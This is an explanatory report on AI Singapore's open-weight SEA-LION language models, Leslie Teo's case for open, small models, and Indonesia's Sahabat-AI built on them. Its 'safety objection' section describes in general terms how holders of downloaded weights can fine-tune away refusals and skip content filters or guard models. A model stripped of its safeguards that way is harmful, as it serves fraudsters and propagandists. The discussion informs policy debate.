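# Leslie Teo on the open release of SEA-LION and its use in Southeast Asia, including Sahabat-AI

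## Who Leslie Teo is and what SEA-LION is

Leslie Teo is an economist and data scientist who directs AI products at AI Singapore, the national AI programme that Singapore launched in 2017 and supports with public research funds. His team builds SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for the languages of Southeast Asia. Anyone may download, run and alter the models. Others in the region have done so, most prominently the Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, whose Sahabat-AI models began as a further development of SEA-LION. Teo publicly argues for keeping the models open and small. Some people in the region doubt that a Singaporean model family, itself built on American and Chinese models, is the right foundation to share.

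### From economics to language models

Teo spent most of his working life in public finance. According to GIC's *Leslie Teo*, he joined the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as an economist in 1996, then moved in 2008 to GIC, the fund that invests Singapore's reserves, and became its chief economist. He worked on bank restructuring, public debt and monetary policy at the IMF, and headed the Financial Surveillance Division at Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, according to his AI Singapore staff biography, *Dr Leslie Teo*.

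Teo changed fields in 2019. He stepped down from GIC in April, aged 50, and agreed to start in August in a data science role at Grab, the ride-hailing and payments company, according to finews.asia's *Grab Nabs Ex-GIC Chief Economist*. At Grab he worked on problems such as congestion patterns and safer bicycle paths. He then ran data and strategy at the insurer Great Eastern Life, and added a master's degree in data science from Berkeley to his doctorate in economics. In an April 2024 interview, Tech For Good Institute's *Increasing Southeast Asian Representation in AI*, Teo said he had moved to AI Singapore about a year and a half earlier, which would be late 2022. He also sits on the United Nations Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to *Leslie Teo*, his author page at The Business Times.

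Leslie Teo, who runs a product team, is a different person from Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information. She led the renewal of the country's AI strategy in 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Josephine Teo*.

### The problem and the programme

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. If that writing is mostly English, the model is trained on little Indonesian or Thai and answers less well in those languages. Teo told the Tech For Good Institute that most models learn from Western data, which leaves them with biases and gaps in performance for a region of 600 million people.

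Part of the problem comes from the tokeniser, a program built before the model is trained. It splits text into the tokens that the model reads, which are words or pieces of words. Developers fit the tokeniser to sample text so that it keeps frequent strings whole. If the sample is mostly English, the tokeniser keeps common English words whole but splits a Thai or Burmese word into several tokens. A sentence in Thai or Burmese then takes more computation and uses more of the model's limited input than the same sentence in English. Teo's team compared tokenisers on their "fertility" (the average number of tokens per word) and on the share of words they split, and then wrote its own. That tokeniser had a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, according to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION*.

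SEA-LION's funding came from a S$70 million (US$52 million) initiative that Singapore launched in December 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained*. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital sector, set it up with AI Singapore and the research agency A*STAR, and the National Research Foundation pays for it. SEA-LION gets only part of the S$70 million. The two-year initiative also trains researchers, supports work on AI governance and funds a second model family, A*STAR's MERaLiON, which specialises in speech, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. Public funding continued after the two years, and AI Singapore still named the Foundation as funder of a SEA-LION model in May 2026.

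The government's stated ambition for the models is modest. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told the SEA-LION Summit in November 2025 that SEA-LION was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" but one grounded in the region (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*).

### How a regional model comes about

A model stores what it learns in numbers called parameters. Its size is usually measured by how many it has, so a "9B" model has nine billion. A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random numbers and needs trillions of tokens to get a strong model. It is cheaper to start with a base model that somebody else has already trained and train it further. Continued pre-training trains the model to predict the next token in a large amount of new text, for instance in one region's languages. Fine-tuning is shorter and uses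 selected examples, typically a request paired with a good answer, to teach the model to follow instructions or do a particular job.

AI Singapore built the third version of SEA-LION in 2024 by taking Gemma 2, a 9B model from Google, and continuing its pre-training on 200 billion tokens. The run lasted ten days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips (there was also a machine with eight more), according to AI Singapore's model card, *Gemma2 9B CPT SEA-LIONv3*. About 42% of the text was in Southeast Asian languages, counting Tamil but not Chinese or English. Another 25% came from mainly English sources, 20% was computer code and 13% was Chinese. Mixing in familiar material like this is the usual way to keep a model from losing old skills as it gains new ones.

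According to the same data table, AI Singapore had roughly 22 billion distinct tokens of Indonesian but only about 0.3 billion of Lao. It ran the regional encyclopaedia and news text through the model four times to stretch the limited supply. Javanese and Sundanese are among the model's thirteen languages, but neither has its own row in the table. After the continued pre-training, AI Singapore fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. GoTo then repeated both steps on the published base version for Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, which produced one of the first Sahabat-AI models.

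GoTo could do this because SEA-LION has open weights, which means AI Singapore publishes the parameters and anyone can download, run and change them within the licence. Strictly, an open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that an outsider could in principle rebuild it. IMDA calls SEA-LION "fully open-source", and much of the press uses the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters for every version after the first.

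### The versions

| Version | Release | Parameters | Languages | Base model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Nov 2023 | 3B, 7B | 11 | None (from scratch) | MIT |
| v2 | 2024 | 8B | English, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and others | Llama 3 (Meta) | Llama 3 |
| v3 | By Nov 2024 (9B); by Mar 2025 (8B, 70B) | 8B, 9B, 70B | 13 (9B) | Gemma 2 (Google); Llama 3.1 | Gemma; Llama 3.1 |
| v3.5 | 2025 | 8B, 70B | 13 | Llama-based v3 | Llama 3.1 |
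| v4 | Aug 2025 | 27B | 11 | Gemma 3 | Gemma |
| v4, Qwen edition | Oct–Nov 2025 | 32B | 119 in the base model | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 for the base model |
| v4, Apertus edition | Feb 2026 | 8B | At least 7 | Apertus (Swiss universities) | MIT |
| v4.5 | May 2026 | 27B, 5B | 8 (27B) | Qwen3.6; Gemma 4 | MIT (27B) |
| v4.8 | Sept 2026 | 30B, 120B | – | – | – |
| v5 | Nov 2026 | 5B to 397B | – | Qwen, Nemotron (Nvidia), Gemma | – |

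AI Singapore built only the first generation of SEA-LION from scratch. SEA-LION debuted in November 2023, according to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*. NVIDIA's *sea-lion-7b-instruct* gives 31 January 2024 as the release date of a 7B version that could follow instructions. From v2 onwards, according to AI Singapore's version list, the team trained on top of other developers' models. It also stopped using its own tokeniser. The team chose Gemma partly for its vocabulary, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, and v3 uses Gemma's tokeniser unchanged.

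The scale of modern pre-training makes the move easy to understand. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and the Qwen edition of SEA-LION added 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). That addition is less than 0.3% of the base model's training data. For the Gemma edition of v4, AI Singapore continued pre-training on about 500 billion tokens, according to its *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B*.

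AI Singapore had already used Google's Gemma instead of Meta's Llama for the first v4 model three months earlier, so its move to Qwen was not the clean break from one supplier to another that TechNode's headline suggests. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4*, the download page for that generation, lists Gemma, Qwen and Apertus editions. AI Singapore seems to treat base models as interchangeable and to release on several at once. The Qwen edition did matter to Alibaba, which announced it in Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025).

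Fine-tuning has meanwhile grown from a small final step into most of the work. For v2 the team used around 100,000 English examples and 50,000 in regional languages, according to AI Singapore. The Apertus edition used 6.4 million, according to Featherless' *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026). Version 4.5, which team member Montalan (2026) announced on 20 May, relies on distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the output of a stronger one. The 27B model learned to reproduce the probabilities that a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters assigned to each next token. The team then merged models, combining the parameters of separately trained versions into one. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes no continued pre-training.

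The newest release in late 2026 is v5. LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, an independent index, lists five v5 models for November 2026, from a 5.1B Gemma edition to a very large Qwen one. The index dates the v1 models to September 2024, ten months late, and its introduction still lists v3 as the latest version. It also gives the largest v5 model 569 billion parameters, although the model's name gives 397 billion. These errors make the specifications less trustworthy, but LLM Reference last refreshed the page on 18 November 2026, so v5 was evidently out by then. The largest model is also a departure for a family that IMDA advertises as "small and efficient", though the smaller editions continue.

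### What is public, and on what terms

AI Singapore has put the weights of every version from v1 to v4.5 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. In November 2024 it also promised openness on pre-training data, training code, fine-tuning data and tests. For v1, that covers practically everything that went into the model. For v2, v3, v3.5 and the Gemma and Qwen editions of v4, it can cover only the regional training that AI Singapore added, because Meta, Google and Alibaba have not published the training text for their base models. Apertus is the one base model whose developers, a Swiss team, also released their data and code.

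v4.5 is less open. AI Singapore names the fine-tuning dataset but notes on the model card that its public datasets are subsets of a broader corpus, and the card includes code for running the model but not for training it. LLM Reference tags v4.8 as open source but not v5, though this may mean little because the index shows only a few tags for each model.

All the tests are public. The main one, SEA-HELM, covers question answering, translation, summarising, reasoning, detecting toxic language and knowledge of local culture. It also tests instruction following, where a model fails if it does the task correctly but replies in the wrong language. In November 2025, the Qwen edition of v4 ranked first on SEA-HELM among open models under 200 billion parameters. AI Singapore runs the test and also develops the model, so the ranking is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be, but other people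 can download the test data and check.

AI Singapore releases its own contributions under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice, but it cannot waive the terms of a base model. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and derived models must have "Llama" at the start of their names, as in "Llama-SEA-LION". Google's terms for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 prohibit a list of uses and require anyone who passes the model on to bind the next user to the same list. These terms also apply to GoTo's Gemma-based model. The Apertus edition and the 27B model of v4.5 carry the MIT licence without these conditions, so some newer models have fewer licence restrictions than those of 2024.

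AI Singapore says on the SEA-LION v4.5 model card that it has not aligned the model for safety or tested it against hostile prompts, and it tells developers to do their own safety training. It also publishes separate safety models called SEA-LION Guard, the latest of which dates from October 2026, according to LLM Reference.

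## Teo's case for open weights and smaller, cheaper models

Teo has defended SEA-LION in public since its first release, and his argument has widened. In 2024 he talked mostly about people whom English-first models serve badly. By 2026 he was also warning that foreign suppliers might raise their prices or cut off access.

### The arguments, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024 Teo asked whether everyone in Southeast Asia should have to "adapt to the machine", or whether people who speak no English should be able to use it too, according to South China Morning Post's *Singapore builds ChatGPT-alike to better represent Southeast Asian languages, cultures*. In an interview that year, Hirdaramani's *How ASEAN's first large language model will support businesses*, he gave the example of *ojek*, the Indonesian word for any motorcycle taxi, which Meta's Llama 2 might confuse with the ride-hailing company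 Gojek. He thought this hardly mattered for a simple question but did matter in customer service and on questions of values.

Critics also pressed Teo on values. He told the South China Morning Post that Western models had a "West Coast American bias" and that SEA-LION was an attempt to rebalance it. The newspaper reported that Llama 2's and GPT-4's answers about Indonesia's former president Suharto mentioned his human rights record, while SEA-LION's focused mostly on his achievements. Aliya Bhatia, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, warned that government-backed models could spread a revisionist view of history. One question to a first-generation model is weak evidence of a slant, but a model trained on local text will also reflect the gaps left by local censorship.

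Teo also argues that openness brings in other people's work. He told Hirdaramani that AI Singapore would gain if others took its data and built better models, because the programme is "not driven by profit and loss". In April 2024 he told the Tech For Good Institute that his team was releasing data and tests to encourage joint work on the region's models. In GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, his colleague Mark Pereira adds that published datasets let outsiders see what data the developers used to train the model.

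Teo also said in 2024 that SEA-LION's small size meant businesses could deploy it faster and fine-tune it more cheaply. He told Hirdaramani that companies use several models in practice, so a small one can fit a specific need even if GPT-4 is more powerful. The cost argument is sound because a computer has to hold every parameter in memory and, in most models, use every one for each token. The costs of running and fine-tuning a model therefore both rise roughly with its parameter count. According to a 2025 AI Singapore paper that Teo co-wrote, all the fine-tuning of the 9B SEA-LION v3 model took about 1,350 GPU hours, or roughly a week on one machine with eight H100 chips.

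Teo made his argument about dependence last, at a public-sector event on 5 May 2026. He said that AI looks cheap at US$100 because suppliers subsidise it. If the price jumped to US$5,000 or a supplier restricted access, reliance on outside models could become a strategic risk, according to GovInsider's *Is AI the next layer of digital public infrastructure?*. Kenneth Tiong, an opposition member of Singapore's parliament, made much the same argument that month. He pays about US$200 a month for an AI coding service and compared its price to the cheap fares ride-hailing companies offered until they won their markets, according to The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (2026).

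The US$5,000 figure is best read as an illustration. A fifty-fold rise would run against the trend Teo describes in one of his essays, which The Business Times summarises as saying that the cost of AI is "falling dramatically". The two positions are partly compatible, because a customer pays the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. *Cheaper AI is better* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that companies' AI bills had become unpredictable by June 2026 even as token prices fell. That supports a warning about rising bills more than one about a sudden jump in price. The risk of losing access does not depend on price.

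Teo does not conclude that the region should avoid outside models. He told the May audience that a model is only an artifact, and that a country needs to be able to evaluate and fine-tune models and to keep local people who can do both. In December 2025 he had similarly advised companies to use the best tools from anywhere but keep critical data and strategic capabilities under their own control, according to SCB 10X's *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (2025).

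### Three phases and what each one saved

In the same December talk, Teo divided SEA-LION's history into three phases. In the first, his team trained a model from scratch to prove that regional data makes a difference. The 7B model took 26 days on 256 Nvidia A100 chips and the 3B model took 14 days, according to Computer Weekly. That is about 160,000 GPU hours for the 7B model.

Teo had a legal reason for training SEA-LION from scratch. He told Computer Weekly that his team used only non-copyrighted text, although copyrighted text is often better, so that users would not risk copyright claims. Building on Llama 2 would have defeated this purpose, because Meta had not disclosed the model's training data.

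The second phase was continued pre-training on other developers' models. The ten-day run for the 9B version of v3 used about 15,000 GPU hours. This tenfold drop overstates the saving, because an H100 is much faster than an A100. A fairer measure is the amount of computation, which grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens:

- **v1, 7B:** 7 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens = 7 × 10²¹
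- **v3, 9B:** 9 billion parameters × 200 billion tokens = 1.8 × 10²¹

The v3 model therefore needed about a quarter of the computation, and it was far stronger because Google had already done most of its training. But AI Singapore gave up the copyright protection, because Gemma's training text is as secret as Llama 2's.

SCB 10X says continued pre-training reduces "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old skills during new training. But AI Singapore's researchers treat forgetting in their paper as a side effect of that training, which they had to counteract. They chose the mixture of regional, English and code text by running small trials of 10 billion tokens each. The Llama version still became worse at following instructions, and the team restored the skill through fine-tuning and several rounds of merging with other models.

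Teo describes the current phase as one of smaller, more efficient and safer models that run on standard laptops. These models save money for users, but not necessarily for AI Singapore. The Gemma edition of v4 has 27 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion tokens. Multiplying the two gives 13.5 × 10²¹, a rough guide to training compute and nearly twice the figure for v1.

### What fits on a laptop

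The memory a model's parameters occupy is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte.

| Model size | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |

A laptop with 32 GB of memory can hold the 9B model at either precision, but the 27B model only after quantisation. The 4-bit version of the 27B model leaves about 18 GB for the operating system, other programs and the text the model is processing. Real files are somewhat larger than the table's figures because quantised formats store extra numbers for converting the parameters back.

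The laptop models of the current phase are three times the size of the 9B model that AI Singapore released in 2024. They fit on a laptop because of quantisation, a form of compression. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, the Gemma edition of v4 ranked fourth of 55 models on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's test of regional languages, and ran on a 32 GB laptop. The laptop must be running a compressed copy, which may not be the version that was ranked, and compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

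Laptop use matters because many small firms and developers in the region have no access to clusters of AI chips, according to Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion powering AI tools for migrant workers, local businesses*. Speed is also a limit, because the laptop has to read all the parameters from memory to produce each token. If it reads 100 GB per second, a 13.5 GB model produces at most about seven tokens per second. That is enough for one person drafting a letter, but a company with thousands of customers asking questions at once would still need a server.

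### How well the models perform

The v3 paper contains the most detailed published evaluation. AI Singapore compared its 8B and 9B models with five others that have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Two, Sailor2 and SeaLLMs, also specialise in Southeast Asian languages. The researchers tested the models in Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil with SEA-HELM, and in English with six standard tests. They left out Lao, Khmer and Filipino for lack of proper tests, so the results do not cover some of the languages with the least text.

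The third column below is recalculated from the paper's detailed scores. It averages the general language scores in all four languages and the instruction-following scores in three of them.

| Model | Published SEA-HELM average | Mean of the seven scores | English average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 9B (Gemma) | 69.35 | 72.9 | 35.43 |
| SEA-LION v3 8B (Llama) | 61.84 | 66.9 | 30.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.33 | 67.3 | 28.86 |
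| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.58 | 57.9 | 27.93 |
| Sailor2 8B | 43.13 | 43.7 | 16.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.48 | 54.1 | 27.88 |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | 39.19 | 43.3 | 22.49 |

In the published averages, the 9B SEA-LION leads Google's own tuned version of Gemma 2 by 14 points. The detailed scores do not support so large a gap, because SEA-LION's biggest lead on any of them is 10.5 points, for following instructions in Vietnamese. The averages probably cover different tasks for different models. On the recalculated mean, the lead is 5.6 points, and plain Gemma 2 is level with the Llama-based SEA-LION. Gemma 2 also did better than the 9B SEA-LION in extended conversation in Indonesian and Thai, though worse in Vietnamese.

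Regional training still helped, especially for the weaker base model, Llama 3.1, which gained nearly 13 points on the recalculated mean. Much of that gain came from Tamil, where its score rose from 15 to 44. The English results suggest that regional training improved the models without weakening their English. SEA-LION's lead over Gemma 2 in English is less impressive than it looks, because about 60% of it comes from one mathematics test on which Gemma 2 scored 0.23 and Qwen2.5 scored zero. Scores that low may mean that the grading program could not read the format of the answers.

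These 2025 results are for models that developers have since replaced, and the 2026 comparisons are patchier. In *Low-Resource Multilingual Understanding on ASEAN Lang*, the benchmark aggregator Wizwand lists March 2026 averages over eleven tasks in Southeast Asian languages: 55.76 for the 27B SEA-LION v4 and 42.84 for its base model, Gemma 3. OptiMer, a newer method for merging models, reached 68.07 starting from SEA-LION and 68.38 starting from plain Gemma 3. Teo hoped others would make this kind of improvement, but starting from SEA-LION gave OptiMer no advantage.

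A personal software repository from April 2026, *gemma4 SEA*, lists the Qwen edition of SEA-LION v4 first among 62 models on the full SEA-HELM test. It also gives Google's new Gemma 4 31B about 82.4 on the knowledge portion, three points ahead of Qwen 3.5 27B. A score on one portion can't be compared with scores on the full test, so it is unclear from these results whether Gemma 4 had overtaken SEA-LION. AI Singapore still moved to newer Qwen and Gemma models in May with SEA-LION v4.5.

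In May 2025 Teo said that SEA-LION performed "close to the frontier" and could serve as a companion to larger models such as ChatGPT, according to Malay Mail. Six months later Tan, speaking for the government, said it was not a frontier model. The two statements are compatible if Teo meant tasks in regional languages, where SEA-LION has ranked near the top since its early versions. If he meant general ability, he claimed more than the evidence supports. His remark is also hard to reconcile with his 2024 statement that SEA-LION was not trying to compete with the big models.

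### Whether cheap general models weaken the case

Singapore's government is happy to use cheap foreign models. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, called innovations that lower costs, such as China's DeepSeek, "very welcome", according to Fortune (2025). CNA's *China's cheaper AI tokens a double-edged sword for Asian businesses* (2026) reported that low-cost Chinese models had become attractive to businesses across Asia by June 2026, although experts warned that price was only one consideration. A firm that wants to keep costs low and finds a general model's Indonesian good enough has little reason to choose SEA-LION.

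The argument about dependence also applies to other open models. Qwen and Gemma have open weights, so a firm that has downloaded either can keep running its copy whatever Alibaba or Google later charges for online services. Fear of a US$5,000 bill is therefore a good reason to keep an open model available, but the reason to prefer SEA-LION has to be its better performance in regional languages. The size of that advantage varies with the language and the base model.

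AI Singapore itself depends on other companies for new base models. If Google and Alibaba stopped publishing weights, SEA-LION's existing versions would keep working, but AI Singapore would have to build the next version on an ageing base model. Going back to training from scratch would be expensive. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* describes building on an open foundation model as the cost-effective way for a country to get its own model. AI Singapore reduces the risk by using base models from several suppliers, in keeping with Teo's advice to diversify in AI as investors do.

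General models do less to weaken the part of Teo's case about skills and tests. Someone has to test whether a cheap new model can handle Burmese or Tamil, and a team that has built SEA-HELM and adapted several base models is well placed to do it. Zenobia Chan takes a similar view of the region's needs in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), arguing that local relevance, continuous availability and political access matter more than which great power has the most capable model.

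### The safety objection

Once someone has downloaded SEA-LION's weights, AI Singapore cannot withdraw that copy, filter the requests made to it or block an abusive user, as a company that runs its model as an online service can. The person who holds the copy can also fine-tune it to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The low cost that Teo praises makes this easier, because a fraudster can also afford to adapt a model that is cheap enough for a small business to adapt.

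In October 2026, Josephine Teo said that malicious users can bypass safeguards such as content filters, user verification and testing before release by using openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). Her warning is awkward because her government funds a family of such models.

The best reply is that SEA-LION adds little to what is already public. Its 27B v4.5 model builds on Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download from Alibaba. A criminal who wants help with hacking would lose almost nothing if AI Singapore kept its version private. The reply is weaker for fraud and propaganda, where fluent Thai or Filipino is useful to the criminal. Further training can also weaken a base model's safeguards even when nobody intends it, and AI Singapore acknowledges that it has not aligned v4.5 for safety. The added risk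 is probably small. One could measure it directly by giving SEA-LION and its base model the same harmful requests in regional languages and counting how often each complies.

Teo has not answered this objection directly. His closest response is a remark from December 2025, reported by SCB 10X, that "Trust makes you faster". He meant that people will adopt a model sooner and share more data if they believe that it understands their culture and that its makers do not intend it to replace them. This responds to developers who think that attention to safety and ethics slows them down, but it does not address malicious users, who can exploit a model without trusting it. AI Singapore's separate safety models, SEA-LION Guard, can screen requests, but they have the same limitation because a dishonest developer can leave them out.

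## Sahabat-AI and other models and services built on SEA-LION

GoTo, which runs the Gojek ride-hailing service and the GoPay payments app, began using SEA-LION in early 2024, according to Malay Mail. GoTo's chief data officer, Ofir Shalev, said that training a model from scratch was "often prohibitively expensive", so the company continued pre-training an existing model instead. That work led to Sahabat-AI (*sahabat* is Indonesian for a close friend), which GoTo started with Indosat, Indonesia's second-largest mobile operator. The two companies launched the first models in Jakarta in November 2024.

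### From Gemma to Sahabat-AI

The 9B model is the best documented of the family. It is built on the base version of SEA-LION v3, which AI Singapore made by training Google's Gemma 2 on 200 billion more tokens. GoTo and AI Singapore continued the pre-training on about 50 billion tokens and then fine-tuned the result.

The model card, GoTo's *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1*, lists the text used for continued pre-training. About 55% was Indonesian, 28% came from mainly English web pages, research papers and forum posts, and 11% was computer code. Javanese and Sundanese made up 3% each. The team had only 0.39 billion distinct tokens of Sundanese and trained the model on them almost four times. AI Singapore, which also supplied the starting model, provided 27 billion of the 28 billion Indonesian tokens from its own text collection, the SEA-LION Pile.

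The continued pre-training ran for seven days on 32 H100 chips, or 5,376 GPU hours, about a third of what AI Singapore used to turn Gemma 2 into SEA-LION v3. Fine-tuning and a further round of training on preferred answers took six hours on eight H100s, or another 48 GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of US$3 an hour per H100, the computing for all this training would cost about US$16,000. Salaries, data collection and failed trial runs would add to that, probably by a lot. Multiplying parameters by tokens, as before, gives 0.45 × 10²¹, about 6% of the figure for the 7B model that AI Singapore trained from scratch in 2023, which supports Shalev's reasoning.

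The team fine-tuned the model on about 448,000 pairs of instructions and answers in Indonesian, 96,000 in Javanese, 98,000 in Sundanese and 129,000 in English, according to NVIDIA's *gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct* (2025). Software generated many of the instructions, and the team selected others from public collections with the help of native speakers.

Teo argued that open release would let others build on his team's work, and Sahabat-AI is the most prominent example. But AI Singapore also did much of the work on it. On the model card, GoTo lists 28 developers from AI Singapore, including Teo, and ten of its own. A draft of the card, kiliangoto's *additional proofreading*, also lists GoTo and AI Singapore as joint funders, though the published card has no funding line. The project is good evidence that a company can adapt SEA-LION cheaply with its makers' help, but weaker evidence that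 a company could do as well with only the published files.

### What the extra training changed

GoTo and AI Singapore added tasks in Javanese and Sundanese to SEA-HELM, then tested the base models on the expanded benchmark. The English column shows the average score on six standard tests.

| Base model | Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese | Average of the three | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
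| Gemma 2 9B | 58.6 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 59.0 | 13.3 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B | 62.4 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 60.9 | 22.0 |
| Sahabat-AI 9B | 60.0 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 64.1 | 19.6 |

Sahabat-AI scores 3.2 points higher on average than SEA-LION, the model it is built on, and all of the gain comes from Javanese and Sundanese. It scores 2.4 points lower than SEA-LION in both English and Indonesian, even though Indonesian is the national language and makes up more than half of the new training text.

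One possible explanation for the Indonesian result is repetition. SEA-LION v3 had already been trained on AI Singapore's Indonesian text, so much of the 27 billion tokens may have repeated what it had learned, while the Javanese and Sundanese text added new material. Chance may also have contributed, because the team used only 100 to 1,000 questions from each dataset, but it is less likely to explain the gains of 6.5 points in Javanese and 5.5 in Sundanese.

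The table also roughly shows what SEA-LION contributed. AI Singapore's training improved Gemma mainly in Indonesian and English and did not improve it in Javanese. The later training on 50 billion tokens produced most of the improvement in the two regional languages. GoTo might have done nearly as well by training plain Gemma 2 on the same tokens. The model card does not include that comparison, so the benefit of starting from SEA-LION remains uncertain.

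Most people would use the fine-tuned version. According to NVIDIA, it scored 64.2 in Indonesian, against 63.4 for Google's own fine-tuned Gemma 2, and led by eight points in Javanese and almost six in Sundanese. On IndoMMLU, a set of Indonesian school exam questions, it answered 62.6% correctly and Gemma 61.4%. The comparison includes the older SEA-LION v2.1 but not v3, which the model was built on. An Indonesian business that serves customers only in the national language would have gained little from choosing this model over Gemma, but one with customers among the 70 to 80 million Javanese speakers had a much better reason to choose it.

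### The 70-billion-parameter model

In June 2025 the partners released a much larger model. It works in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese, Batak and some international languages, according to GoTo's *Sahabat-AI Gets Smarter* (2025). They also opened a chat service to the public on its own website and inside the GoPay app. Contributors from five Indonesian universities, including student interns, worked on the model.

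The 70-billion-parameter model can run on as few as two H100 chips, according to IT Brief Asia's *Indosat & GoTo launch multilingual AI model for Indonesia* (2025). This is consistent with its size, since the parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits each and two H100s have 160 GB of memory. The remaining 20 GB has to hold every conversation the model is processing, so a busy public service would need more chips. IT Brief Asia says the low requirement helps organisations with limited resources, but this is not one of the laptop models that Teo recommends. Even at 4 bits each, the parameters need 35 GB, more than a 32 GB laptop has.

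Indosat provides the service's computing through GPU Merdeka, a cloud service that its subsidiary Lintasarta runs on Nvidia chips. GoTo says all the service's data and processors are in Indonesia or on users' own servers. A bank or ministry can therefore use the model without sending its data abroad. This advantage over a chatbot hosted overseas comes from the location of the servers, so Lintasarta could offer the same protection with Qwen or Gemma.

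The 70B model probably descends from Meta's Llama by way of SEA-LION rather than directly, but its origin is harder to establish. The model card, which a user has copied to Ollama's *Llama-Sahabat-AI-v2-70B-IT*, doesn't list a parent model. It lists the Llama 3.1 licence and tokeniser, which would fit either origin. AI Singapore already had a 70B model under the same licence, which it had trained on about 200 billion more tokens, according to its *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B*. The best evidence is on Hugging Face, where GoTo describes its 70B, 9B and 8B models as having "SEALION-based foundations". The model card also lists AI Singapore as co-developer.

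There is a similar ambiguity about the 8B model. Gomes writes in *Indonesia Tech Leaders Team With NVIDIA and Partners to Launch Nation’s AI*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that Indosat fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B for Sahabat-AI. The post does not mention SEA-LION, but it is compatible with GoTo's description because SEA-LION v2 was itself developed from Llama 3 8B.

The developers did not align the 2024 models for safety. They describe the larger 70B model as aligned for "general safety topics" on the model card that Ollama hosts, but still tell users to do their own safety training.

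### A national model without a business case

Vikram Sinha, Indosat's chief executive, argues for a national model mainly on grounds of bias. He told The Information that a model built in the United States or China is certain to be biased, and that countries which do not develop their own AI will become mere "consumption markets". Patrick Walujo, GoTo's chief executive when the 70B model launched, made the more practical argument that Sahabat-AI was already lowering costs and improving service at GoTo, but he gave no figures.

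The argument about bias is plausible but mostly untested. The published scores measure skills such as translation and answering questions, and a model can translate Javanese well while keeping the biases of the English text it was first trained on. Sahabat-AI's developers began with an American model and added a comparatively small amount of text. This may have changed the model's biases somewhat, but these tests don't show how much.

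Indosat had some ideas for making money from the project. It could reach rural customers who speak neither English nor Indonesian, and people who use AI services buy more mobile data, according to Lim (2025), in *Indonesia’s Indosat and Goto unveil a new ‘sovereign AI’ that can chat*. It could also sell AI services to call centres or charge for a premium search tool. Indosat had not disclosed how much it had invested.

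A year later, Sinha said that if he asked his team to make a business case for Sahabat-AI, "They don't know how" (Gordon, 2026, *Indosat CEO Vikram Sinha is building an AI for Indonesia’s local languages*). He was confident that a case would emerge, and described the model as a platform for Indonesian start-ups to build on. He also said that Indosat had not promoted it with the aim of increasing daily or monthly users.

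Indosat has other AI businesses. It rents out processing power, with customers in banking and mining, and has begun offering Google's Gemini to its mobile customers. When he presented the Gemini partnership, Sinha told analysts that he saw room to raise revenue per customer. Indosat can therefore sell AI without relying on Sahabat-AI. GoTo, by contrast, can use a model to cut its own costs without selling it. The company intended the 70B model for jobs ranging from food delivery search to customer support, according to DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*. It also planned to connect the first models to Dira, a voice assistant that books rides and pays bills.

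### The project in late 2026

By late 2026 the two founders appeared to be concentrating on different things. GoTo was still releasing models. In October it released a 27B model for Indonesian and four regional languages, according to The Jakarta Post's *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026). It is unclear which model it was built on, because Gemma 3, Qwen3.6 and SEA-LION all come in 27B versions. By then GoTo had also begun to present its models on Hugging Face as GoTo-AI.

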